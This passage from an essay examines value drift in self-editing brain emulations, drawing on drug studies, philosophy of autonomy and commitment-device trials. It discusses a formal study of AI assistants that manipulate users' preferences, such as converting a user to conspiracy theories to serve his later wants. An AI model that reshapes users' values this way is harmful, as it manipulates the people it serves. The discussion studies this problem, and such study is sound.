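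This is a closer parallel to value drift than anything in the psychedelic studies. The patient wanted help with one problem, and the treatment changed his motivations. He may not notice anything wrong, because a desire caused by a pill may not feel different from any other. A man who has begun to bet on horses can easily believe he does it because he has retired, has free time and has always liked horses. The patients whose electrodes left them wanting to see a cathedral or go bowling seem to have been in the same position.

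However, a patient can feel an urge to gamble without valuing gambling. Some of these patients probably hate what they are doing, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The surveys counted compulsions but did not record whether patients endorsed them, so they are evidence that a drug can change motivation unintentionally, and much weaker evidence about what the patients ultimately cared about. Most patients on the drugs also had no such disorder when Weintraub and colleagues interviewed them.

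### Agreeing to become someone with other values

A doctor who prescribes a dopamine agonist can tell the patient roughly how many people develop compulsions, so consent to that risk looks much like consent to any other side effect. But consent at the start is not enough, because a patient who later wants to gamble may also want to keep taking the drug and say nothing about the gambling. Someone has to keep asking about compulsions during treatment, and it helps to ask the patient's family as well.

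Psychedelics raise a different problem, because the person may be hoping for a change in outlook. Timmermann and colleagues argue that anyone offering these experiences may have a duty to warn people that their basic beliefs could change. An atheist can be warned that some people come away believing that plants have minds, but she can't learn from the warning whether she would be glad to believe it. She could ask people who have been through it, but the experience may have altered their judgement. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences of this kind transformative. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* found that even among scientists who study these drugs, those who had taken them thought more highly of their power to transform people and society. That could be because taking the drugs changed their views, or because enthusiasts are more likely to try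 them.

Regret is more informative than approval here, because someone who is unhappy with her new beliefs has reached that judgment despite the drug's effects on her. *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study of people who suffered existential distress after psychedelic experiences, shows that such people exist. Similarly, if an edited copy of an emulation said "I wish I hadn't", its report would deserve more weight than one saying that all was well.

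Consent also matters because other people may want someone's beliefs to change in a particular direction. According to Filter, Nayak and colleagues warned that organisations could use psychedelic therapy to push people towards a political or religious ideology.

### Whether people who change want to change again

Drugs would support the idea of a slippery slope only if the changes they cause also made people more willing to accept further changes.

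The most suggestive evidence comes from an old study, described in *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, that followed up 247 people ten years after they had taken LSD. It found positive changes in personality only in the 23% who had gone on to take LSD again. This fits a slippery slope, in which the first dose changes people and the change leads them to take more. But it would also fit if the later doses caused all the change, or if people who were already changing for other reasons were drawn to LSD.

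Newer data are mixed. In Timmermann and colleagues' survey, people who had used psychedelics more often were further from physicalism before the ceremony, but the correlation was weak (0.22). First-timers then shifted more than the sample as a whole, by 0.73 standard deviations against 0.46 after six months. If the change in beliefs were a runaway process, experienced users should have shifted at least as much as beginners. Their smaller shifts fit better with a change that levels off, as with the Gandhi whose limit falls by less than he does, but could also mean that they had less room left on the scale. In Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' trial, volunteers who had taken psilocybin before reported about as much change in their values as those who hadn't.

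Among Berlin students who tried a psychedelic, the typical number of drugs they had used rose from three to six in a year, while it stayed at two among students who never took psychedelics. At least one of the new drugs was the psychedelic itself, and the survey can't show which drug came first or whether one led to another.

None of these studies measured whether people whose values had shifted became more willing to shift them further, so evidence for a slippery slope is missing. Researchers could collect some by asking volunteers, before and after a randomly assigned first dose, how much further they would let a drug change them. Even a clear result would only concern willingness to take one kind of drug, which can grow because people enjoyed the drug rather than because their standards fell.

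### Exact doses and no prescriber

An emulation could control an edit far more precisely than anyone can control a drug, but the outcome would still depend on the mind that received the edit and on what happened to that mind next. Drug outcomes likewise depend on more than the dose. MacLean and colleagues adjusted the dose to each volunteer's body weight, yet only some volunteers had a complete mystical experience. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found no difference in reported value change between doses of 10 and 25 milligrams.

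An emulation could undo an edit completely with a reset, whereas a dose of psilocybin can't be taken back, and a Parkinson's patient who comes off a dopamine agonist recovers slowly and may still have debts. An emulation could also repeat edits as often as it liked. In MacLean and colleagues' study, psilocybin sessions lasted eight hours and were at least three weeks apart, a schedule that allows at most about 17 a year. An emulation could make 17 edits in a morning, with no need to recover and no time to hear from friends between them.

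The Parkinson's patients need a new prescription every few months from a doctor who has not been taking the drug, a protection that an emulation might lack.

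## Telling corruption from moral growth

A safeguard that stopped an emulation's values from ever changing would keep it from ending up like Gandhi at the bottom of the slope, but the same safeguard would have kept a defender of slavery from becoming an abolitionist. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts about AI that influences people, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that such an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. An emulation that edits itself could make either mistake, so it needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one.

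Three invented cases show how hard it is to tell corruption from moral growth. In the first, a young man grows up among slaveholders and thinks slavery is natural. Over 15 years he reads accounts by people who escaped from it, loses several arguments, befriends a freed man and ends up campaigning for abolition. At 20, he would have been disgusted by the beliefs he holds at 35. In the second, Gandhi has taken fifty of the pills in Scott Alexander's thought experiment, receiving a million dollars for each. He is now half as reluctant to kill and regrets nothing, although before the first pill he would have chosen to stop at five. In the third, an emulation whose wife has died edits its brain to stop grieving. It thought about the edit for a month beforehand, is glad of it afterwards and still remembers her perfectly.

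### Seven stages

In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described how his own values might go wrong if he kept changing them in a direction he approved of. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself value other people more. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he decides to value all sentient creatures equally. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has defined sentience clearly, so he extends his concern to everything alive. But viruses make the boundary of life unclear too, so Armstrong 5 decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, so he makes himself value everything. Armstrong 7 is then horrified that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should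 try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong thought this outcome was possible but not inevitable. He wanted his present values to take precedence in any large conflict with the values at the end of such a process, and he gave Armstrong 7's values no extra weight because Armstrong 7 had started out as him. He pointed out that torture could probably make him accept any values, and those values would also have developed from his own.

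Readers disagreed about which step was the first mistake. One chose step one, because someone who doesn't know what he is doing would be very lucky to get the early steps right. Another chose the last step, because it was plainly wrong, while the earlier ones had some reasons behind them. A third objected to step four, because a blurred boundary between sentient and non-sentient things doesn't make all living things equally sentient. Another reader found step five circular, because "worthwhile things" just means things worth valuing.

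A reader noticed that "more altruism" can mean either caring more about others or counting more things as others. If the reason for caring about others is that they can suffer, concern should spread to many animals but stop before it reaches viruses and rocks. Armstrong 1 could have used this reason to decide in advance where to stop. But he would have needed to know that suffering was what mattered, and he was planning to revise moral judgements of that kind.

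It would be simpler to look ahead and reject any path that ends somewhere horrible, but this can also block moral growth. Armstrong says he would change the path after seeing where his wish for altruism leads. Another reader pictured an 18th-century white man who refuses to support rights for black people because he correctly predicts that the same arguments would then support rights for women, which horrifies him.

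### Asking the earlier self, the later self or both

One test is whether the earlier self, given an accurate description beforehand, would have approved of the change. This works well for Gandhi, who would have approved of taking five pills and rejected taking fifty. It fails for the abolitionist, because his younger self would have rejected what he became.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this test and several others in a formal model of an AI assistant whose user's wants can change, partly because of what the assistant does. It compares eight rules for deciding which of those wants the assistant should serve. Every rule either encourages the assistant to influence the user in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be practical.

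In the paper's main example, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would love them if the assistant turned him into a believer. An assistant that serves Bob's original wants never shows him any. But if Bob already believes the theories when the assistant learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him and win him back if he loses interest. Early approval can therefore lock in a bad starting point.

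It can also let through a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he will find the life repellent. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

One rule is to judge a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards, since people usually know more later. A patient who fears an operation may be the best judge of it a year later. But under this rule, Carroll and colleagues' assistant has "carte blanche" to convert Bob, because the converted Bob will be delighted. Letting Bob judge each moment as it comes does little better. Converting him loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, so the total is positive by the third.

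An emulation's approval of its new values is no evidence of moral growth if an edit produced that approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can distort their users' judgement, counts a change of moral view as genuine learning if the user has reflected on what the chatbot said, integrated it thoughtfully, and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. These criteria are reasonable for people talking to a chatbot, which can flatter them but can't directly adjust their sense of authenticity. They are less reliable for emulations, which could edit that sense in themselves.

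Requiring approval from the versions before and after an edit looks safer. It would allow a man to learn to control his temper with his children, since he wanted to change and is glad he did. Carroll and colleagues tried a strict form of this rule, under which every version of the person that could arise must find the result at least as good as what would have happened without the assistant. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does. The rule would also have stopped the abolitionist. Yet it allows the emulation to delete its grief, since both versions are happy with the edit, and some people would think the widower had lost something neither version could see.

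Carroll and colleagues noticed that they could make a sinister influence look welcome by changing the story in an example while keeping all the numbers. The abolitionist and Gandhi examples form such a pair. In both, the original would have objected to the final result, the final version is content with it, and every version in between approved of the next step. A rule based only on which versions approve therefore cannot permit one of these changes and forbid the other.

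### Whether the change came through reasons

The obvious difference between the two men is that the abolitionist changed because he learned things about slavery, while Gandhi changed because he took pills, without learning anything about killing.

Philosophers who think that autonomy depends on a person's history have tried to make this difference precise. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests, so their dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Mele argued that Ann's values are her own and Beth's new values are not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

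This separates the abolitionist from somebody whom a cult has brainwashed, but Mele's definition has an exception that matters a great deal here. He doesn't count people as compelled to hold a value if they arranged the bypassing themselves. The exception makes sense for a smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove a craving. For a self-editing emulation, it excuses almost everything, and it excuses Gandhi too, since he took every pill voluntarily. (Mele was asking whether a person's values are his own. Someone can be fully responsible for having become worse.)

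The test in John Christman's account, first published in 1991, is whether people would resist the way they acquired a desire if they examined it. Their reflection must be minimally rational and unimpaired. The abolitionist can review the books and conversations that changed his mind and accept how each one influenced him. Gandhi at fifty might also examine his history and feel no resistance. Whether he passes depends on whether a pill that weakens his objection to killing also impairs his reflection about killing. It seems to, but then any change in what people care about, including the abolitionist's, could count as an impairment of their later reflection.

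Ammann distinguishes corruption from growth mainly by whether the person controls the change. In her examples, one person suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for weeks and slowly comes to love it. Another comes to love jazz because a cult has used drugs and coercive persuasion on her. The result is the same, but only the first person directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it. Ammann offers this as a starting point and doesn't think it covers every case. For emulations, the criterion is incomplete because an edit could remove the wish to turn back, even if a saved snapshot still made turning back possible.

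A change reached through reasons also isn't guaranteed to be good, since every Armstrong had an argument for the next stage. And some welcome changes involve hardly any argument, as when a man who never cared for children falls in love with his newborn daughter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a harder case, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now sees this as close to brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. The novel wouldn't bypass his judgement in any obvious sense, and the facts don't settle which of his two views is right.

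### Choosing for a self who will want other things

In three recent books, philosophers consider the problem from the perspective of the person who has to decide. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that change both what people know and what they care about, such as having a first child. In her most famous example, a person can become a vampire, and all their friends who have done so recommend it. The person can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Paul suggests that the person can still choose rationally, based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

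That advice may help the widowed emulation, which can't know in advance what it will be like to remember its wife without pain. But it is bad for Gandhi. He objects to the pills because of the people he might kill, and he can object without knowing how killing them would feel.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how someone can work towards a value that they don't yet have. A student who takes a music appreciation class wants to love classical music, but can't yet say what is good about it. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because they rest on a partial grasp of a value that the student hopes to grasp properly later. The early abolitionist fits this description well if he begins with an uneasy feeling that he is failing to see something about the people around him. Gandhi doesn't fit it, because he accepts the change for money and has no inkling that caring less about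 murder would reveal anything worth seeing.

A useful question about any self-edit is whether the emulation wants the new value because of what it has glimpsed in it or because of something else that comes with it. The widowed emulation wants the relief that comes with its new value. But sincere aspiration can go wrong too. Armstrong 1 sincerely aspires to be more altruistic, and a recruit to a violent group may sincerely aspire to be as ruthless as its leader.

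Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the decision as one that past, present and future selves share. The person scores each option by taking a weighted average of how good the different selves think it is. Suppose the original Gandhi gives a life without pills 6 out of 10 and a life after fifty pills 2, while Gandhi at fifty would give his own life 9. If the later self's share of the weight is *w*, and the original has the rest, the pills score

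2 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 2 + 7*w*

A life without pills scores 6, because a later Gandhi who had taken none would agree with the original. Taking the pills therefore scores higher if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Pettigrew discusses reasons for giving some selves more weight than others, but he doesn't derive a single correct set of weights, and the choice here depends on them. The method also assumes that the selves' scores are comparable. An edit that made the later self rate every life 10 would score better without improving anything.

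### What a wiser self would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to avoid relying on what any actual self wants. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". By the same standard, a change in one person is growth if it brings them closer to what they would want under those conditions.

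Yudkowsky's examples concern a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that, at a deeper level, Fred does not want to kill Steve.

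Yudkowsky also distinguishes extrapolations by distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once somebody explained it to him. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would make it much easier for very distant selves to veto things than to demand them, because a warning that Fred will regret something requires less trust than an order he can't understand.

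Yudkowsky meant the test to leave room for moral growth, and slavery was one of his examples. The abolitionist's views were plausibly at a medium distance from those of his younger self. Gandhi's pills don't give him knowledge or make him more the person he wished to be. But Armstrong wrote the story of the seven stages as an objection to this proposal. A person who repeatedly gets their wish to be more altruistic might end up as Armstrong 7.

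Defenders replied that greater intelligence would help Armstrong notice his bad arguments, and that a process that reached such a result must have extrapolated him wrongly. The second reply may well be true, but it abandons the test, because people who judge the process by whether they like the result are already using some other standard.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, in which complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something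 precious or its values have just become alien.

Telling corruption from moral growth requires knowing which ways of improving a mind can be trusted, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing them. Full information isn't enough, because the order in which people learn things might affect where they end up, and the information doesn't tell them how to settle conflicts between their values. Their present opinions about good reflection could be mistaken too. Asking what they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to vote by the best method. Their approval of how they were changed doesn't show that the change was good either, because brainwashing could easily produce someone who regards brainwashing as enlightenment.

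One commenter suggested changing a mind in small steps, with each version approving the next, and Carlsmith found this reasonable. The commenter mainly had in mind fixing the most obvious flaws first, and expected the method to lose its value after a few steps. That caution is needed because in Gandhi's slide, too, each version approves the next small step.

Carlsmith concludes that there is no hidden answer for people to discover. They can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers, but they have to choose whom to listen to, and that choice partly creates who they are. This may be the right account of human life, but it offers little protection to an emulation, because Gandhi at fifty can create himself by choosing just as well as the original can.

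### If some moral views are correct

If there are moral facts, the right test may simply be whether a change brings a mind closer to them, which is growth, or further from them, which is corruption. A man who once accepted slavery and became an abolitionist improved because slavery is wrong, whatever his younger self thought. Someone who agrees with Hanson that attitudes mostly adapt to circumstances would doubt that such improvement happens often.

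The test is hard to use because a mind unsure whether to edit its moral judgement would have to check the result with that same judgement. That judgement could be confident and wrong, as it was for many slaveholders who believed they had the moral facts on their side. Readers of Armstrong's story discussed an indirect check, which is to see whether minds with very different values converge on a few sets of values after reflection. Convergence might mean that morality is objective, but it might also mean that the process matters more than the starting values, as when a cult's methods produce agreement among its members.

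A bad process can also produce a good result. If someone secretly gave the slaveholder a pill that made him abhor slavery, the people he then freed would be no less free. But he wouldn't understand why slavery was wrong, and the person who drugged him could give him any other opinion the same way.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to the three cases, with "yes" meaning that the change passes.

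| Test | Abolitionist | Gandhi after fifty pills | Emulation without grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original approves beforehand | no | no | yes |
| The final version approves afterwards | yes | yes | yes |
| Both approve | no | no | yes |
| The change came through reasons and evidence | yes | no | no |
| The person directed it and could have stopped | yes | yes | yes |
| The person aspired to the new value | yes | no | probably not |
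| A wiser self would want it | probably | probably not | unclear |
| The result is morally correct | yes | no | unclear |

Four of the tests separate the abolitionist from Gandhi. No one can apply two of them, a wiser self and a correct result, with confidence without first answering the moral question. The other two concern how and why the person changed, which an outsider could partly investigate without deciding who is right. These two are the most useful for an emulation, although the seven stages show that a change can pass both and still end in disaster.

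Since each test fails in some cases, one option is to require several at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) does this for AI systems that influence their users, setting five conditions. The person must endorse the change at the end, and their beliefs about the facts must be no less accurate. Their wants, goals and values must support one another, and the AI must keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants. The fifth condition limits how far the person's preferences can move from what they would have been under some baseline, capping both the distance at any moment and the sum of the distances over time.

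By analogy, if the baseline were Gandhi without pills and the first cap were 5 points, he would have to stop after five pills, however small each pill's effect seemed. The cap on the sum is stricter, because his first five pills use up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points, and staying at 95 uses up 5 more at every later step. But a cap that stops Gandhi at 95 would also stop the abolitionist early. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where people's existing preferences contain discrimination, addiction or violence. Somebody has to decide which preferences are harmful in order to choose a better baseline.

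The edit that left the emulation without grief fails the test of reasons, but so would a cure for Charlie's depression, and most people would want Charlie to have one. A change that bypasses judgement isn't always corruption, so an investigator would have to find out what else the edit removed. Suppose someone told the emulation that there had been a mistake and its wife was alive. If it rushed to see her, the edit had taken away the pain and left the love. But if it was only as pleased as people are by good news about a neighbour, its values had changed without either version noticing.

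When the tests leave real doubt, waiting may be safer, because an emulation can make a postponed edit next year but may never want to undo a bad one. That is a good reason for the widower to wait, since he alone suffers from the delay. But other people would have suffered for every year the slaveholder took to be sure.

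## Fixed rules and bright lines as a defence

An emulation that can't reliably tell corruption from growth could decide before its first edit which edits it will refuse, and then refuse them without judging each on its merits. But later versions might prefer to drop the rule.

### A line that stands out and a cost for crossing it

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 12:20, but it is a Schelling point because each person can expect the other to think of it.

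In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander applied the idea to the successive versions of one person. A Schelling fence is a Schelling point that a person, or a series of selves, commits to defend on a slippery slope. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted that he would keep his oath, he could give his dearest possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

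The friend's penalty for crossing the line has to be large enough to deter Gandhi. Suppose the possessions are worth $3 million to him. At 95, if he thinks only about the next pill, he would lose $3 million to gain $1 million, so he refuses. But if he plans to take five more pills and stop at 90, he comes out $2 million ahead. And once the friend has destroyed everything, no penalty is left to deter him from taking more pills. A separate penalty for each further pill would be safer.

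A line that stands out can work without any penalty, because it changes what Gandhi expects to happen if he crosses it. At 95 he would like to move to 90, but he doesn't want to end up at 0. If 95 is the only level that later Gandhis would respect, crossing it means ending up at 0, so he stays where he is. If he believes he will stop at 90, the line at 95 doesn't protect him. Alexander admits that the Gandhi at 95 would be eager to swear a new oath at 90. Apart from the first oath, there is no reason to stop at 95 rather than 90, so the most natural line is probably to take no pills at all.

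Alexander handles his late nights with *Civilization* the same way. At midnight he compares going to bed with playing all night, rather than with playing ten more minutes, because he expects to play all night if he abandons the one time that stands out. If he first thinks about the problem at 12:01, he may find 12:10 hard to defend as a stopping time and do better with "as soon as I finish this turn".

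### A bargain among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the best-known theory of why people need such lines. He argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's present value is

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, with delays in days, and a man can have 50 after one day or 100 after four. The smaller reward is worth 50/2, or 25, and the larger is worth 100/5, or 20, so he takes the smaller one. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards were worth about 4.2 and 6.7, and he fully intended to wait. He changes his mind when the smaller reward is two days away. An agent with a constant discount factor, like those in the theorems about goal preservation, would never switch, because a three-day wait would always reduce the larger reward's relative value by the same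 proportion.

Now suppose the man will face this choice every ten days, and he believes he will always choose as he does today. He then compares two whole series of rewards.

| Number of choices he counts together | Always taking 50 | Always waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 33.5 |

He waits when four choices are at stake, although he is just as impatient as before. Ainslie describes this as a bargain among successive selves. Each self gives up a small reward as long as it expects the later ones to do the same, and a single lapse is evidence that they won't. A bright line helps because it makes a lapse unmistakable. Someone who has resolved to drink moderately can argue every night about whether that night's glass counts as a lapse, but if he has resolved never to drink, any glass does.

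*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives a mathematical model of why one lapse would predict others. In the model, people don't know how strong their own will is. They remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted, so they treat a lapse as a sign of weakness. Someone who loses enough confidence stops attempting anything that needs willpower. The fear of reaching that point can lead even a weak-willed person to resist temptation today.

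In the model, a flexible rule permits exceptions in real hardship, such as skipping a run in a storm, but it breaks down when people can't tell afterwards whether their excuses were genuine. Under a bright-line rule, any exception looks like weakness. Weak-willed people then persevere when the task is easy, but strong-willed people persevere even when they ought to stop. At worst, a rule becomes compulsive, and strong-willed people drive themselves on to prove their strength while weak-willed people give in anyway.

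An emulation could check its excuses for breaking a rule against a snapshot of itself from the time, so it might find a flexible rule easier to keep than a person would. But the same records might also let it see directly how strong its will was. It would then learn less about itself from a lapse and have less reason to fear one. Edits would also make its record out of date. If an emulation resists temptation 40 times and then edits its patience, those successes are poor evidence of what it will do next.

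Philosophers have asked whether it is rational to keep a resolution when breaking it looks better. Michael Bratman argues that a person has reason to stick to a plan if they would later be glad they had, and sorry if they hadn't. This supports keeping a resolution to go to bed at midnight, but it doesn't help Gandhi. After ten pills he would not be sorry, and if he stopped at five he might regret the money he gave up.

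Richard Holton's account suits Gandhi better. Holton thinks temptation tends to distort people's judgement as well as their desires, so it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering resolutions when tempted. The Gandhi at 95 wouldn't have to agree with the original about the sixth pill, as long as he didn't reconsider the question. But his present judgement seems fine to him, so he needs some reason to think it is the distorted one. An emulation would need to trust its earlier self's warning over its own opinion, at least about further edits.

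### Commitment devices in practice

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now to penalise a later choice or make it impossible. Much of the evidence comes from smokers. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which a bank in the Philippines offered some of 2,000 smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months, customers took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

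Only 83 of the 781 people who received the offer signed up. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. At a surprise test a year after the offer, when nobody had any money at stake, those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which about 9 to 15% passed. But 66% of those who signed up still failed to quit, even though they had chosen the penalty freely and knew exactly what would trigger it.

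Few people will risk their own money to quit smoking, but the threat of losing it seems to work well on those who will. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) enrolled 2,538 Americans. When the programme offered about $800 for quitting, 90% accepted. When it required a $150 deposit, to be returned with another $650 for quitting, only 13.7% did. More people therefore quit for six months in the reward programmes (15.7%) than in the deposit programmes (10.2%), compared with 6% of those who got only the usual help. Yet among the minority who would have accepted either kind, deposits raised the quitting rate by an estimated 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did.

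The timing of the offer also seems to matter. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, paid low-income smokers to quit for two months and let some of them stake the payment on staying off cigarettes for four more. Of the 59 people who could commit the money before earning it, 26 did, but none of the six who got the choice after earning it did. Six people are too few to prove much, and the trial was too small to show whether committing helped people quit. But the pattern fits Ainslie's theory and suggests that an emulation should bind itself before anyone offers it an attractive edit.

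People are also poor at choosing how strongly to bind themselves. *When Commitment Fails* reports a trial of a savings account whose customers set their own instalments and penalty for falling behind. The account raised average savings a good deal, but 55% of customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the author's review of similar studies found that often more than half of people who adopted a commitment failed to follow through.

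Some people who sign commitment contracts may not understand what they need. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found that about half of the people who chose contracts to go to the gym more often also chose contracts to go less often. An emulation's willingness to sign a commitment would therefore be weak evidence that it had correctly identified its own weaknesses.

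None of these trials compared a bright line with a looser rule. Research on alcohol comes closer, because some treatment programmes aim at abstinence and others at moderate drinking. In 1984 Martha Sanchez-Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 70 problem drinkers to one goal or the other. Both groups drank much less, and their results did not differ significantly over two years. Most of those assigned to abstinence ended up drinking moderately. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues found no clear advantage for abstinence in randomised trials. These results count against the idea that a bright line is always easier to keep, though they may not apply to people with the most severe addictions.

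A strict rule can also make a lapse worse. In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students milkshakes before asking them to taste ice cream. Non-dieters ate less ice cream after a milkshake, but dieters ate more, apparently because they had already broken their diets and saw no point in holding back. Psychologists call this the "what-the-hell effect". The effect may be less common outside the laboratory. In a 2009 study by Janet Tomiyama and colleagues, dieters recorded what they ate in daily life, and breaking a diet did not lead them to overeat afterwards.

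Even a rare collapse of its rule could be serious for an emulation. A dieter who gives up for the evening can start again at breakfast with much the same wish to lose weight, but an emulation that made ten forbidden edits in an evening might no longer want to return to its rule.

### Where an emulation could draw the line

Nobody has tested a rule for self-editing, so the case for any particular line rests on argument. A good line should stand out, so that later versions of the emulation have no equally natural place to move it. It should also be checkable, so that they can't cross it and plausibly claim they haven't.

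| Line | How well it stands out | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| No self-edits | very well | that only experience has changed the brain |
| Only reversible edits | poorly | that a usable snapshot exists |
| Only repairs | fairly well | that a setting has returned to its original value |
| Nothing that touches valuation circuitry | fairly well | that no edit changed anything on a list of cells and connections |

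An inspector could enforce a ban on all edits by replaying the emulation's life. If the simulation always gives the same result from the same starting state and inputs, the inspector can load a snapshot from 2 p.m., feed in the recorded inputs and compare the result with the snapshot from 3 p.m. Any direct change to the brain would show up as a difference. Replaying everything would double the computation needed to run the emulation, but spot checks would catch most long series of edits. If the inspector replayed a random tenth of all hours, an emulation that edited itself in 20 separate hours would have only a 12% chance of escaping. Even a ban on all edits is hard to define exactly, since somebody still has to set the emulation's hormone levels and fix bugs in the simulation.

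A rule that permits only reversible edits excludes almost nothing, because a good snapshot taken beforehand makes any edit reversible in principle. In practice, reversal depends on the edited version agreeing to go back, and nobody can determine from the snapshot whether it would.

The "only repairs" rule relies on a distinction that people already use in medicine, but it is vague. An emulation might start by treating its depression, then its gloomy temperament, and then being less cheerful than its neighbours. A precise version would allow only edits that return a setting to its value at the time of the scan. That would be easy to check, but it would rule out a cure for Charlie, who was depressed when scanned.

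The ban on editing valuation circuitry addresses value drift most directly. Software could enforce it by rejecting any edit that changed a listed connection. But compiling the list would require a better map of human motivation than anyone has, and an unlisted edit could still change values indirectly. Faster learning might make the emulation more easily swayed by bad company, and a better memory for insults might make it less forgiving. The list's exact boundary would also be open to bargaining. If the list covers 40,000 cells, a later version of the emulation could reasonably ask why it should not cover 39,900.

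Rizzo and Whitman show how such bargaining can undo a rule. They imagine a law that spares murderers with an IQ of 70 or below from execution. Courts could apply it without gradually changing the limit, but someone could still ask why the limit should be 70 and not 69, and change the law itself one point at a time. They expect a limit to hold better if people can see a reason for it. They also point to the US voting age, which is arbitrary but hard to change because it is set in the Constitution. An emulation could do something similar by requiring a much longer delay to change its rule than to approve an edit.

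They also suggest treating a rule as a presumption, which allows exceptions but requires whoever wants one to produce evidence. Arguing that a new edit barely differs from a permitted one would not be enough, because that is no evidence that the edit is safe. Charlie could get his cure by showing that he was ill. Each exception could become a precedent for the next, but exceptions don't always spread. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he thinks such exceptions to free speech can become stable lines once tradition supports them.

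On these grounds, a ban on all edits, with a narrow and strict exception for illness, looks like the best of the four lines for an emulation that mainly wants to keep its values. It would be much less suitable for an emulation that had to compete for work.

### Edits that weaken the rule

The main objection to fixed rules is that an emulation relies on the same brain it is editing to follow them. People keep resolutions partly because they would feel guilty about breaking them, fear setting a precedent or worry about where a lapse might lead. An edit that reduced guilt or worry could remove the emulation's reasons for following a rule without changing the rule's wording.

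The damage could build up quickly. Suppose an emulation is tempted to break its rule once after each permitted edit, and at first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in. If that chance stayed the same, the emulation would have about a 10% chance of giving in at least once over 100 edits. If each permitted edit made it 5% more likely to give in than before, the chance would be about 94%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that permits many edits has to protect whatever makes the emulation keep the rule. A ban on all edits avoids this problem for as long as the emulation obeys it, because there are no permitted edits that could weaken its commitment to the rule.

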